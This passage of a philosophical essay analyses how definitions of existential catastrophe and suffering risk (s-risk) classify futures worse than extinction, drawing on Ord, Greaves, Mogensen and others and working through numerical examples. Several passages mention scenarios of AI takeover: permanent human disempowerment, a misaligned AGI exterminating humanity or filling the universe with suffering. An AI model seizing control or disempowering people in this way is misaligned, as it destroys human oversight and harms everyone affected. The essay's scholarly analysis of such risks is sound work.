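In his later book, Ord explicitly includes cases with a remote chance of recovery, so Example B counts. But it is still odd to call humanity's potential "destroyed" if humanity goes on to fulfil it.

Greaves makes the problem more precise by imagining a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. She first considers defining potential as the value of the best future still possible, a reading that Ord discusses in a note. Potential in this sense can fall over time but never rise, since a future that is already impossible cannot become possible later. The dictatorship doesn't reduce it, because the best future, in which the regime falls and humanity flourishes, is still possible. On this reading the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, which Greaves takes to be the wrong answer.

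This result does not depend on how much the regime's subjects suffer. A regime worth 0.05 and a regime worth −10,000 both leave potential at 1 if each has a 1% chance of falling. On this reading, a small chance of escape is enough to stop a future from counting as an existential catastrophe, even if that future will almost certainly be far worse than extinction.

A more basic problem, which Greaves points out, is that hardly anything is strictly impossible. A quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom after its extinction, so even extinction might leave the best possible future unchanged. Counting only realistic possibilities would require a probability cutoff, and any cutoff produces odd results. With a cutoff of 5%, a dictatorship with a 4% chance of falling would be an existential catastrophe and one with a 6% chance would not, although people would have almost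 equally strong reasons to prevent either one.

In a note, Ord also considers measuring potential by how well things could be expected to go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this measure too, because it assumes that humanity will act well. That assumption excludes many of the catastrophes that worry people, which are catastrophes precisely because humanity will not act well.

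The difficulty is clearest when the dictator is human. Ord describes our potential as what humanity can achieve through the combined actions of every human, which includes the dictator's. Suppose the dictator could end the regime by choosing to. If "can achieve" covers everything people could do if they all chose well, humanity's potential would be intact even while billions of people lived in misery with no realistic hope. Ord plainly doesn't intend this, since his list of catastrophes includes enforced dystopias.

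Greaves concludes that the sensible way to account for a 1% chance is to weight each future by its probability. Potential then becomes expected value, which makes a lost-potential definition equivalent to an expected-value definition.

### Recent writing about AI

Current work on AI still uses lost-potential definitions, but often describes the end states in terms of who is in control. Growiec and Prettner, for instance, start from Ord's definition but include permanent disempowerment alongside extinction in their formula. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. The formula has no separate end state for suffering, so disempowerment covers both a future where humans live as well-kept pets and one where an AI keeps them in misery.

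Disempowerment is also not quite the same as lost potential. If an AI took control against our will and then created an excellent future, humans would be disempowered, but humanity's potential might survive. That would depend on whether the AI, or the beings it created, counted as part of "humanity" in Ord's broad sense. Conversely, a human dictator could use AI to destroy nearly all of our potential while remaining firmly in charge.

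Forethought gives the example of an AI that conserves some humans the way we conserve giant pandas, a future close to what Ord describes as having "little or no value". A future in which the AI also created vast numbers of suffering minds would meet the same definition of existential catastrophe, so the term does not distinguish the two futures.

MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* counts s-risks under the quality of a surviving future, whereas Bostrom's and Ord's definitions count a permanent miserable dystopia as an existential catastrophe. Someone who combined Ord's probability of existential catastrophe with a value for surviving futures from work that uses MacAskill's division could easily count this dystopia twice. They could also leave it out by assuming that the other source covered it.

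### Results for the four futures

To illustrate how the definitions apply to the test futures, suppose the best future is still achievable at the start, the bearable dystopia is worth 0.05, and the miserable dystopia is worth −1 and inescapable. Suppose also that the mixed future is the universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, and that nobody can ever change the proportions. This future is worth 0.5 if suffering and happiness have equal weight.

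| Future | Existential catastrophe? | Loss if potential stops at 0 | Loss if potential can be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Bearable dystopia | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Miserable dystopia | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Mixed future | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Definitions that count lost potential include both the bearable and the miserable dystopia, which is an improvement on extinction-only definitions. But if potential can't fall below 0, both dystopias and extinction are nearly equal losses, even though people might gladly accept the bearable dystopia to avoid the miserable one.

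The mixed future doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity keeps half its potential. Convergence Analysis would call it a non-existential trajectory change, even though a quarter of the universe suffers forever. But if each unit of suffering counts five times as much as a unit of happiness, the mixed future is worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5, and because it is permanent, it counts as an existential catastrophe. If people could still end the suffering but never did, humanity's potential would remain intact on the best-possible-future reading, however much weight suffering has.

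On the strictest suffering-focused views, extinction may be the best outcome humanity can reach. Humanity then has no positive potential to lose, and if potential cannot fall below 0, even the miserable dystopia destroys no potential. Bostrom's 2013 definition would still count premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even though it is the best of the four futures on these views.

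## Definitions that count lost expected value

The expected value of the future is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord used it to define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". They chose this definition because they had concluded from Example B, in which a regime leaves a slight chance of escape, that potential comes in degrees.

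This definition works well for Example B. The takeover is an existential catastrophe because it removes most of the expected value. If the last hope of escape later disappears, that is another, because it removes most of what remained. If humanity does escape, the takeover is still an existential catastrophe, and the escape is what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases expected value.

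However, the number of catastrophes is a poor guide to the damage. Suppose the takeover lowers the expected value of the future from 40 to 0.4, and the end of hope lowers it from 0.4 to 0. Both events qualify as existential catastrophes, but the takeover does 99 times as much harm.

### Greaves's test

Greaves makes the definition more precise by referring to the expected value "of the future of humanity", with immediate, painless extinction as her benchmark. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

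E[V] − E[V after C] > α × (E[V] − E[V after extinction]).

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future as things stand, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. An event qualifies if it reduces expected value by nearly as much as extinction would, or by more.

Greaves also considers using actual value instead of expected value, so that an event is an existential catastrophe if it does in fact bring about the loss of most of the future's value. Under this definition, nobody could be sure soon after a takeover that it was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might turn out to be short-lived. Even helping somebody cross the road could be an existential catastrophe, because it slightly changes who meets whom and which people are later born, and one of those people might become a permanent world dictator. Greaves thinks one could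 accept this implication, but finds it a little strange.

A definition based on expected value depends on whose probabilities it uses. In an online discussion of the 2015 definition, a commenter objected that merely learning of an approaching comet would lower the expected value and so count as a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt replied that he and Ord had specified objective probabilities to avoid this. Their definition leaves open what makes a probability objective, but he suggested imagining a well-informed outside observer who doesn't know everything.

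Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which are the ones a person's evidence supports. She faces the same objection, and she tests it with a secret lock-in, in which only the inner core of a world dictatorship knows that AI has made the regime permanent. If the public's evidence supports a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, and the future is worth 50 if it falls and 0 if it doesn't, the expected value is 45. When the public discovers the truth, the expected value drops to 0.

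One way to assess the discovery is conditioning, which means updating on it as news. The lock-in then becomes nearly certain, the expected value drops from 45 to about 0, and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves's alternative, counterfactual imaging, considers only what the discovery would cause. Finding a document about the lock-in doesn't make the regime any more permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 10% and the expected value stays at 45. Imaging therefore gives a lot of weight to worlds in which the document is misleading. The takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe because it causes the loss. Greaves prefers imaging for this reason, though she says one could reasonably accept that the discovery is a catastrophe too.

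### A loss twice the size of extinction

If we multiply the scale by 100, extinction stays at 0 and the best future has a value of 100. Suppose the future currently has an expected value of 40 and α is 0.9. Extinction would reduce that expected value by 40, so an event must reduce it by more than 0.9 × 40 = 36 to qualify as an existential catastrophe.

An event that reduces expected value from 40 to 3 causes a loss of 37 and just qualifies. An event that reduces it to −40 causes a loss of 80, twice the loss from extinction. Dividing each loss by the extinction loss of 40 gives 0.925 and 2. If the current expected value is positive, this ratio is above 1 exactly when the event leaves a future worse than extinction.

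The definition can therefore measure the difference between extinction and a worse outcome, which lost-potential definitions can't do if potential can't fall below 0. But it classifies an outcome with a ratio of 0.925 the same way as one with a ratio of 2, so an estimate of existential risk doesn't show the difference unless the forecaster also publishes the ratios.

The test does count any event that takes expected value from above 0 to below 0 as an existential catastrophe, whatever α is, because such an event loses more expected value than extinction would. A terrible regime can therefore qualify even if there is a small chance of escaping it, whereas that chance ruled it out when potential meant the best future still possible.

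A large chance of a terrible outcome may not count as an existential catastrophe, because expected value averages good and bad outcomes together. Suppose the world hands control to an AI, leaving a 62.5% chance of a future worth 40 and a 37.5% chance of one worth −40. The expected value is 25 − 15 = 10. The handover has lowered the expected value by 30, less than the required 36, so it isn't an existential catastrophe, even though it leaves more than a one in three chance of a future worse than extinction. If the bad future then arrives, the expected value falls from 10 to −40, a loss of 50, which does qualify. Forecasters have to be clear about whether an estimate covers only the handover or also what might follow it.

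### When the expected value is already negative

The benchmark works only if extinction would be a loss. Suppose the future has an expected value of −10. Extinction would raise this to 0, which is a loss of −10, so with α at 0.9 the threshold is −9. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is above the threshold, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Extinction doesn't count, because its loss of −10 is below the threshold.

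Some improvements also qualify as existential catastrophes. An event that raises the expected value from −10 to −2 removes four-fifths of the expected harm, but it counts as a loss of −8, which is greater than the threshold of −9. Starting from −10, any event that leaves the expected value below −1 qualifies.

Greaves doesn't do this arithmetic in her paper, but she does consider the case. For simplicity, she assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and says that otherwise existential catastrophe would probably need a different benchmark. She leaves the choice of benchmark open because it is likely to depend on why extinction wouldn't be so bad.

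The problem can also arise for people who are optimistic today. Suppose a regime worth −40 takes over, with a 1% chance that it falls and is followed by a future worth 40. The expected value becomes 0.4 − 39.6 = −39.2. By the formula, every uneventful day under the regime is then an existential catastrophe.

The threshold could be calculated by ignoring the minus sign, so that an expected value of −10 gives a threshold of 9. An uneventful day would then no longer qualify as an existential catastrophe, and a fall from −10 to −20 would. But under the regime, losing the 1% chance of escape would lower expected value by only 0.8, far below the threshold of about 35. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's result, that losing the last hope of escape is a further catastrophe, holds if the regime is worth about 0 but not if it is much worse than extinction.

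Ignoring the sign of the expected value also doesn't help when that value is near zero. If someone thinks the good and bad in the future almost cancel out, leaving an expected value of 0.1, the threshold is a loss of 0.09. A loss of 0.1 would then be an existential catastrophe, even though it is only a thousandth of the distance between extinction and the best future.

Greaves suggests that people who think extinction would be no great loss because of what humans do to animals could use only the value of human lives as their benchmark. Suppose human lives add 30 to the value of the future and harm to animals subtracts 40. The total is −10, but the benchmark is 30 and the threshold for a loss to qualify is 27. Extinction brings a gain of 10, so it doesn't qualify. A dictatorship that removes all the value from human lives and leaves animals as they were causes a loss of 30, so it qualifies.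 This seems right. Greaves expects that even people who don't think extinction would be very bad will want to count at least some of the other catastrophes, such as a totalitarian takeover.

### Views on which extinction is not very bad

How often the benchmark fails depends on how many people reject Greaves's assumption and why. She mentions three reasons for rejecting it, which cause different problems for the formula.

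#### Person-affecting views

On person-affecting views, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist don't miss anything. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) shows how much this matters when judging extinction. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. It might also prevent 10^16 or more future lives, and if only total welfare matters, a one in a million chance of that many lives could outweigh the welfare of everyone alive. If there is no requirement to create happy people, extinction is bad mainly because of the harm to those eight billion.

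Extinction would still be terrible on these views, but it would set a far lower benchmark for lost value. A pandemic that killed almost everybody, and from which the world fully recovered, might reduce expected value nearly as much as extinction would, and so qualify as an existential catastrophe. A permanent regime under which people lived in misery could reduce it many times more than extinction, because these views usually count miserable future lives. Thomas concludes that a great many of these views would support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives.

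Some philosophers think the Asymmetry even makes extinction desirable. Any long future will contain some miserable people. If their misery counts against that future and other people's happiness doesn't count in its favor, it would be better for humanity to end.

Thomas doubts this. He suggests that even if happy lives don't give us a duty to create them, they might still justify going ahead when a few lives will be slightly bad. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, objects to a different step, the assumption that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. He thinks people who accept the Asymmetry have good reason to reject this assumption. He compares three outcomes for two people, where any number above zero represents a life worth living.

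| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | never exists |
| Unequal | 5 | 1 |
| Equal | 4 | 4 |

Unequal isn't worse than Alone, because it only adds a life worth living. Equal is better than Unequal, because it has more total welfare and shares it evenly, so Equal isn't worse than Alone either. Yet moving from Alone to Equal only takes a unit of welfare from Afryea, which is bad, and adds someone with a good life, which is supposedly neutral. The neutral addition has cancelled out the loss. A future with many happy lives and some miserable ones might likewise be no worse than extinction.

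Added lives can also cancel out good things, which is a problem for this defense of survival. Fanciullo describes Johann Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake, much as great works of art are, and that this gives us a reason to prevent its extinction. Mogensen's argument implies that added lives might cancel out even this kind of value, so that extinction would be no worse than survival.

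If survival is neither better than extinction, nor worse, nor exactly as good, that is a harder problem for Greaves's formula than a negative number, because there is no difference in value to multiply by 0.9. Greaves says that people who reject expected value can substitute their own way of valuing uncertain prospects, but this works only if it lets them compare survival with extinction.

#### Suffering-focused views

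Negative utilitarianism, the best-known suffering-focused view, ranks outcomes only by how much ill-being they contain. The standard objection, from R. N. Smart, is that it favours killing everyone painlessly, since we will all suffer a little if we go on living. Mogensen points out that the objection ignores other animals. Human extinction would end human suffering but could raise or lower total suffering, so the view clearly favours extinction only if every being that can suffer dies too.

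Few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously, according to Mogensen, but *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) argues for a related view from premises that many people would accept. The first premise is that some number of lives of extreme torture would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that enough of these barely bad lives can outweigh any group of happy lives. With a few technical assumptions about how to compare populations, Mogensen shows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones. One tortured life can therefore outweigh any amount of happiness.

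Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion. He thinks its most serious problem is that it appears to support extinction, because a long future will almost certainly contain at least one such life. He gives two reasons why it might not support extinction. The threshold for torture could be so extreme that we can't be confident anyone will ever live such a life, and a ranking of populations doesn't by itself determine what we ought to do. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* adds that the objection assumes extinction is bad, and that one may reasonably dispute this, especially if people simply stop having children.

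If one tortured life outweighs any amount of happiness, no ordinary number can represent the value of the future, so the formula can't be applied. On views that give suffering a large but finite weight, the formula works, but the future's expected value may well be negative.

#### Harm to animals

For people who think human extinction would be good because of animals, the sign of its expected value depends on disputed facts about animals. Humans have greatly reduced the numbers of wild animals, and Mogensen cites a mean fall of 28% for land vertebrates over forty years. Whether this counts for or against humanity depends on whether most wild animals have lives worth living.

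Farming raises a similar question. The United States produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007, and Mogensen notes that many people believe they have lives not worth living, though at least one assessment contradicts this. He also describes a theory on which some human lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh them. Someone who accepted this theory could think broilers have bad lives and still regard human extinction as an enormous loss.

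This shows that people can reach a negative estimate of the future's expected value without eccentric assumptions, but not that the estimate is correct. Some argue that a negative expected value is a realistic possibility. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a post on the EA Forum, describes why preventing extinction could have negative value in expectation.

### Astronomical suffering that ends

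Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. She argues for this condition with a case she calls short-lived astronomical suffering, in which a sadist tortures an astronomical number of people this century but leaves humanity's prospects after 2200 unchanged.

Suppose the torture has a value of −60, and the rest of the future keeps its expected value of 40. The total falls from 40 to −20. This loss of 60 is one and a half times the loss from extinction, so the event passes the basic test.

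Whether the loss is permanent depends on how one measures it. The loss is permanent if measured from the 2020s, since nothing that happens after 2200 can undo the torture. But one could also measure the value of the future that remains at each later date. After 2200 that value is 40, the same as it would have been without the sadist, so the loss isn't permanent. Greaves needs this second reading to exclude the case.

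Greaves excludes it because such unrealistic cases would distract from the losses people actually worry about. She grants that the extra condition makes the definition somewhat less simple and less broad. In an EA Forum comment on her paper, Vasco Grilo welcomes the condition because it excludes temporary losses.

But if the case is so unrealistic, its probability is close to zero, and including it would barely change estimates of existential risk. Although the condition that excludes it avoids some distraction, it would mislead people if the case turned out to be less far-fetched than it looks, because it would leave out an event worse than extinction.

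The scenario may be less far-fetched with digital minds. Mogensen reports the argument that software minds could be copied cheaply and reliably, and could make the future extremely bad as well as extremely good. He also describes Robin Hanson's prediction of an economy that relies heavily on "spurs", copies of human minds that exist for minutes or hours to do a single task. Such technology could produce an enormous number of short, miserable lives within a few years.

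Greaves could fairly reply that a civilization able to create so many minds in one century could presumably create even more in later ones, so the burst would have to exceed a much larger future. The case would be realistic only if something stopped people from creating minds on that scale afterwards, such as a lasting ban.

The permanence condition also excludes much longer periods of misery. If a dictatorship kept billions in agony for ten thousand years and a free world then recovered completely, the loss would be temporary on the reading Greaves needs, even if the agony outweighed everything good that followed.

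Even human extinction can fail the condition that the loss be permanent. Grilo thinks another intelligent species would probably evolve if humanity died out. He estimates that a repeat of the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs would have only about a 0.05% chance of being an existential catastrophe. That estimate depends on strong assumptions, including that the new species would be roughly as good as humans. Still, it shows that requiring permanence can reduce an estimate of existential risk by a factor of almost two thousand, even if the chance that everybody dies stays the same.

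### The test futures

The four test futures can keep their earlier values, multiplied by 100. The expected value starts at 40, the two dystopias are inescapable, and suffering and happiness have equal weight.

| Future | Value | Loss from 40 | Catastrophe if α is 0.9? | Catastrophe if α is 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Bearable dystopia | 5 | 35 | No | Yes |
| Miserable dystopia | −100 | 140 | Yes | Yes |
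| Mixed future | 50 | −10 (a gain) | No | No |

The miserable dystopia loses three and a half times as much expected value as extinction does. The mixed future is better than what humanity could expect, although giving suffering more weight would change both that future's value and the starting figure of 40.

Someone who started from an expected value of −10 and valued the four futures in the same way would also get sensible answers, since only the miserable dystopia, of the four, would pass the test. But carrying on as before would wrongly pass it too.

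The bearable dystopia may not count as an existential catastrophe under these definitions. It clearly counts under lost-potential definitions, because it falls far short of the best future. Definitions based on expected value compare it with what humanity could expect, so with α at 0.9, a future worth 5 is a catastrophe only if the expected value was above 50. Two forecasters could agree that this dystopia is worth 5 and has a 10% probability. If one expects 60 from the future and the other expects 40, only the first would include that 10% in an estimate of existential risk.

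## Where astronomical suffering falls under each definition

Whether a suffering catastrophe is also an existential catastrophe depends on how both terms are defined. Early definitions of suffering risk (s-risk) compared an amount of suffering with all suffering on Earth so far, while the later one compares it with the suffering we should expect in the future anyway.

### The wording of suffering risk

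David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the concept of s-risks in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), and credit Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term in 2013. The essay originally defined s-risks as events that would cause astronomical suffering, far more than Earth has seen in its history. Max Daniel kept this comparison in his 2017 talk for the Foundational Research Institute, but specified that the suffering must be severe. A transcript of the talk, *why s risks are the worst existential risks*, uses the phrase "severe involuntary suffering". DiGiovanni doesn't think "involuntary" is essential to the definition, but concentrates on involuntary suffering partly because fewer people dispute that it is bad.

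A civilization spread across many galaxies could easily exceed Earth's total suffering. Suppose it has 10^30 people, nearly all very happy, and one in 100 billion gets a headache each year. That makes 10^19 headaches a year, or roughly 100 million for every human who has ever lived. If small pains add up, the headaches would eventually outweigh all the suffering in Earth's history. Without the word "severe", the definition would count this near-utopia as a suffering catastrophe.

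The Institute still used the old definition in December 2019, with a note that it might soon change. It became the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020). The Center now defines s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. This expectation includes only "action-relevant" suffering, which DiGiovanni explains is suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control. The suffering of aliens in a galaxy we can never influence therefore doesn't raise the threshold for "significant".

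Gloor gave two reasons for the change in a comment on Michael Aird's *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020). First, calling a galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches an s-risk seemed to imply that people should prevent the whole future. Gloor says he and his colleagues never meant this, but many readers told them it was off-putting. Second, the old definition included events that even strongly suffering-focused people wouldn't prioritize, which could make s-risks in general look unimportant. He thinks s-risks under the new definition are unlikely to be negligible on most views that give weight to the long-term future, except perhaps those in which utopia and dystopia trade off one for one.

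The new wording is ambiguous. Suppose an event has a 99.9% chance of happening and would cause 1,000 units of suffering, and nothing else will cause any. Expected future suffering is 999 units, and it rises by only 1 unit when the event happens. By that measure the event is insignificant, even though it causes all future suffering. The Center presumably means to compare the world with the event to the world without it. That difference is 1,000 units, which is clearly significant relative to 999.

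Even on this reading, unrelated news can change whether something is an s-risk. For example, an event that would cause 100 units of suffering qualifies when the expected total is 50. If researchers then discover a 10% chance of a separate disaster that would cause a million units, the expected total rises to about 100,000. The event would be as bad as before, but it is no longer an s-risk because 100 units are now a thousandth of the expected total. This makes sense for a term meant to pick out priorities, but is awkward for one meant to describe kinds of future.

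### Suffering risks as a kind of existential risk

In his talk, Daniel presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risks. He extended both axes of Bostrom's grid of scope and severity. Human extinction affects all future human generations and removes everything valuable. An s-risk can be worse on both axes, because it can affect all sentient life in the universe and adds things that are bad in themselves.

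Daniel illustrates this with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A man breaks the will of an uploaded human mind by speeding up her experience, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Her suffering is severe, but Daniel says the story isn't an s-risk, though it would be if an enormous number of minds were in her position.

Using the grid this way is a problem because it covers only what happens to the victims, while a loss of potential concerns the whole future, including everyone who isn't a victim. A future can therefore fall in the worst corner of the grid even if humanity keeps most of its potential.

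In his talk, as updated in June 2019, Daniel says that some s-risks may not be existential risks if reaching humanity's full potential could involve astronomical suffering. His example is a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. He thinks that seeing this as humanity's full potential seems to require the view that the happiness, or something else desirable, outweighs the suffering. His position therefore allows s-risks and existential risks to merely overlap, although he calls s-risks "the worst existential risks" in the talk's title.

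*Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a wiki entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, makes the claim without Daniel's qualification. It classes s-risks as existential risks under Bostrom's original definition because they threaten to drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth. It adds that most existential risks would greatly reduce the number of future conscious experiences, and that s-risks are a useful reminder that some are frightening because they would cause bad experiences.

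The entry's examples all involve a misaligned artificial general intelligence. In one, it wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilizations, which is both an extinction and a suffering catastrophe. In another, it fills the universe with severe suffering. Both would be existential catastrophes under a lost-potential definition, but humanity would have lost its potential because of the AI even without the suffering. A better test of whether suffering alone meets the definition is a future in which people remain in control and most of them do well, while other beings suffer.

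In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of risks from AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) call s-risks "a special class of existential risks". Their examples include "digital slavery", in which trillions of artificial minds work under terrible conditions. The people who benefit from that work could flourish. If so, humanity might keep most of its potential, and the future would not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's or Ord's definition.

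Grey and Segerie's own definition might include astronomical suffering. They describe existential risks as threats from which humanity could never recover its "full potential". Read literally, this requires much less than the loss of most of that potential, since a permanent loss of even 10% would qualify. All s-risks might then be existential risks, but so would a great many permanent imperfections. But elsewhere, their examples of existential risk from AI are the usual ones of extinction, permanent disempowerment and an unremovable totalitarian regime.

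### Suffering risks as a separate category

In their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor call Bostrom's definition "unfortunate" because it puts vast suffering in the same category as extinction, even though extinction isn't the worst possible outcome under many value systems. They would prefer to treat s-risks as a separate category and use "existential risk" only for "mere" extinction or failed potential.

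They also found that people often used the term for extinction alone. In 2016, for example, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said on its website that it focused on "human extinction-level risks". People who have learned the term from such descriptions won't think of suffering when they hear it, even if the formal definition includes it. Writers can also easily mention hellish futures when arguing that existential risk matters, then discuss only extinction and loss of control.

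There is also a practical argument for separating the two risks, since measures that reduce one may do little about the other. Daniel gives the example of disaster shelters, which may make extinction less likely but, to a first approximation, don't change how the future goes if humanity survives. He also imagines ensuring that a superintelligent AI shuts down by default after 1,000 years. This would hardly reduce the risk of extinction, but it would prevent long-lasting s-risks.

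Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. A tiny proportion of the tickets are utopias on almost any moral view, the better ones contain vast happiness and perhaps some serious suffering, and the worst contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether more tickets are worth having depends on the expected ratio of happiness to suffering and on how much happiness outweighs a unit of suffering. If the expected ratio is 10 to 1, someone who requires three units of happiness per unit of suffering should want more tickets, but someone who requires 100 should instead try to improve the possible futures.

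This is a good reason to estimate the two risks separately, but it doesn't show that they are different in kind. Asteroids and engineered pathogens are both existential risks, even though they also need different precautions.

Althaus and Gloor's clearest example of an s-risk that isn't an existential risk is an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones, or ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. They grant that humanity would lose potential in a weak sense, since the future would be even better if the unhappy beings were happy too.

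The Center kept this example when it changed the definition, but the example may no longer fit. If there is a 1% chance that one in a hundred of those 10^35 beings will suffer, the expected number of suffering beings is 10^31, and another 10^25 would add only a millionth to it. Such an increase is hardly significant relative to expected future suffering, so the event would probably not be an s-risk under the new wording.

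Treating existential catastrophes and suffering catastrophes as mutually exclusive also conflicts with the definitions most writers use. A permanent, miserable dystopia meets Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential catastrophe, whether or not it is also called a suffering catastrophe. Making the categories mutually exclusive would require redefining existential risk to exclude such dystopias.

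### Overlapping categories

Aird thinks that some s-risks are existential risks and others are not, and he draws the two categories as overlapping circles. He introduces the term "suffering catastrophe" for the event, by analogy with "existential catastrophe", because some writers use "s-risk" for both the event and the chance of it.

One of his examples in the overlap is a stable global regime that keeps many billions of people in slavery-like conditions, generation after generation. Another is a dystopia that most people want, in which humanity spreads suffering wild animals to other planets or creates suffering digital minds without ever realising that anything is wrong. Extinction can also be in the overlap, if an AI kills everyone and then runs simulations full of suffering.

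Suffering catastrophes that leave humanity with most of its potential fall outside the overlap. Aird says that which futures these are depends on one's moral theory. On a sufficiently suffering-focused view, anything short of the near-complete eradication of suffering might be an existential catastrophe, and he warns that his diagram may then be inaccurate. The circle for suffering catastrophes would lie wholly inside the circle for existential catastrophes.

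Aird uses two different standards. When a reader asked why he classed a decision to lock in vast nonhuman suffering as an existential catastrophe, he replied that such a future was quite likely not close to the best possible one, so locking it in would prevent humanity from ever getting close. But his post requires the destruction of the vast majority of humanity's potential. A permanent future worth 0.5 is an existential catastrophe by the standard in his reply but not by the one in his post.

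He adds a more speculative case in a footnote. If vast numbers of beings are suffering elsewhere in the universe, and humanity could one day help them, human extinction might be a suffering catastrophe. Extinction would still have the value 0 on the scale used here, because the scale counts relieving that suffering as part of the value of survival. So a suffering catastrophe need not be worse than extinction.

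The overlap position fits the published definitions best of the three. Some suffering catastrophes are existential catastrophes under every kind of definition, including extinction-only ones. Others qualify only if suffering is given enough weight.

### How much weight suffering needs

The universe that is three quarters happy and one quarter suffering shows roughly how much weight that is. If each unit of suffering has k times the weight of a unit of happiness, its value as a share of a wholly happy universe is, as before,

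V = 0.75 − 0.25k.

Suppose that the mixture is permanent, that a wholly happy universe is the best future, and that an existential catastrophe means losing more than 90% of the best future's value. The mixed universe is then an existential catastrophe when V is below 0.1, that is, when k is greater than 2.6.

At k = 2.8, for example, the universe's value is 0.05. That makes it an existential catastrophe, but still slightly better than extinction because k is below the break-even point of 3. With a threshold of 50% instead of 90%, the universe would count as an existential catastrophe for any k above 1. These figures are only illustrative, since Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague and nobody has measured how intense the happiness and suffering would be.

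The required weight rises quickly as the suffering share gets smaller. If a fraction s of the universe is suffering and the rest is happy, the 90% threshold requires

k > 0.9/s − 1.

A universe that is 1% suffering counts as an existential catastrophe only if k is above 89. For Althaus and Gloor's future, in which one being in ten billion is unhappy, k must be about nine billion. That future counts as one only on views that give suffering an extreme weight or absolute priority.

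The calculation assumes that a wholly happy universe was possible. Daniel's qualification covers the case where the mixed universe is the best that humanity could achieve, perhaps because the happy three quarters depend on the suffering quarter. Humanity then loses no potential by ending up there, so the universe isn't an existential catastrophe under a lost-potential definition for any k. This is true even if k is above 3, when extinction would have been better than the mixed universe.

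Expected-value definitions give a similar threshold. On Greaves's test, with her suggested 90%, the mixed universe counts if its value is less than a tenth of what the future was worth in expectation beforehand. Call that expectation E, measured on the same ethical view. The condition is 0.75 − 0.25k < 0.1E, which gives

k > 3 − 0.4E.

If E is 0.4, k must be above 2.84. For any positive E up to 1, the threshold is between 2.6 and 3. People who give suffering more weight usually also expect less from the future. If E is negative, the test does not work, as is the case for other futures.

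### Other suffering that doesn't count

Some suffering doesn't affect the result because the person assessing the future doesn't think the victims matter, or doesn't think they can suffer. Suppose the suffering quarter of the universe consists of digital minds. Someone who believes that no computer can feel anything will assign that quarter a value of zero and the universe a value of 0.75, whatever k is. DiGiovanni notes that whether such minds could suffer is philosophically controversial. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every physical fact and about the weight of suffering, but disagree about whether this future is an existential catastrophe.

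Factory farming is a smaller example of the same problem. DiGiovanni reports that people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and that the number had reached about 70 billion a year by 2020. He thinks technology has plausibly raised the average quality of human life while enabling massive increases in suffering. An assessment limited to humans would include the improvement but not the animals' suffering. If a future civilization did something similar across many planets, forecasters who ignored its victims could call it a great success.

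Suffering can also fall outside an expected-value definition because it was already expected. On the earlier scale, where the best future is worth 100, suppose the good things in the future are worth 59 and there is a 95% chance that the future will also contain suffering worth −20. The expected value is 59 − 19 = 40. When the suffering occurs, the expected value falls to 39. Greaves's test requires a fall of more than 36, so this isn't an existential catastrophe, even though the suffering is half as large as the future's original expected value.

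If a bad outcome was already expected, no single event is to blame for it, so an estimate of existential risk can be low because the forecaster is pessimistic. This problem is greatest for suffering that results from continued neglect. DiGiovanni describes "natural" s-risks, in which suffering goes on without anyone causing it, much as wild animals suffer today, because future civilizations don't make preventing it a priority. Nothing new has to happen for such a risk to come true. Lost-potential definitions avoid this problem because they compare the future with the best one available, however unlikely that was.

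Suffering that ends is a further exception, because both lost-potential definitions and Greaves's preferred definition require a permanent loss.

### Hyperexistential risk

Ignoranceprior and colleagues define "hyperexistential risk" as the risk of "fates worse than death" on an astronomical scale. They say that all s-risks are arguably hyperexistential, because a universe filled with severe suffering would probably be worse than death, but that it isn't clear whether all hyperexistential risks are s-risks. Althaus and Gloor note that Bostrom has used the similar term "hyper-existential catastrophe" for what they call an s-risk.

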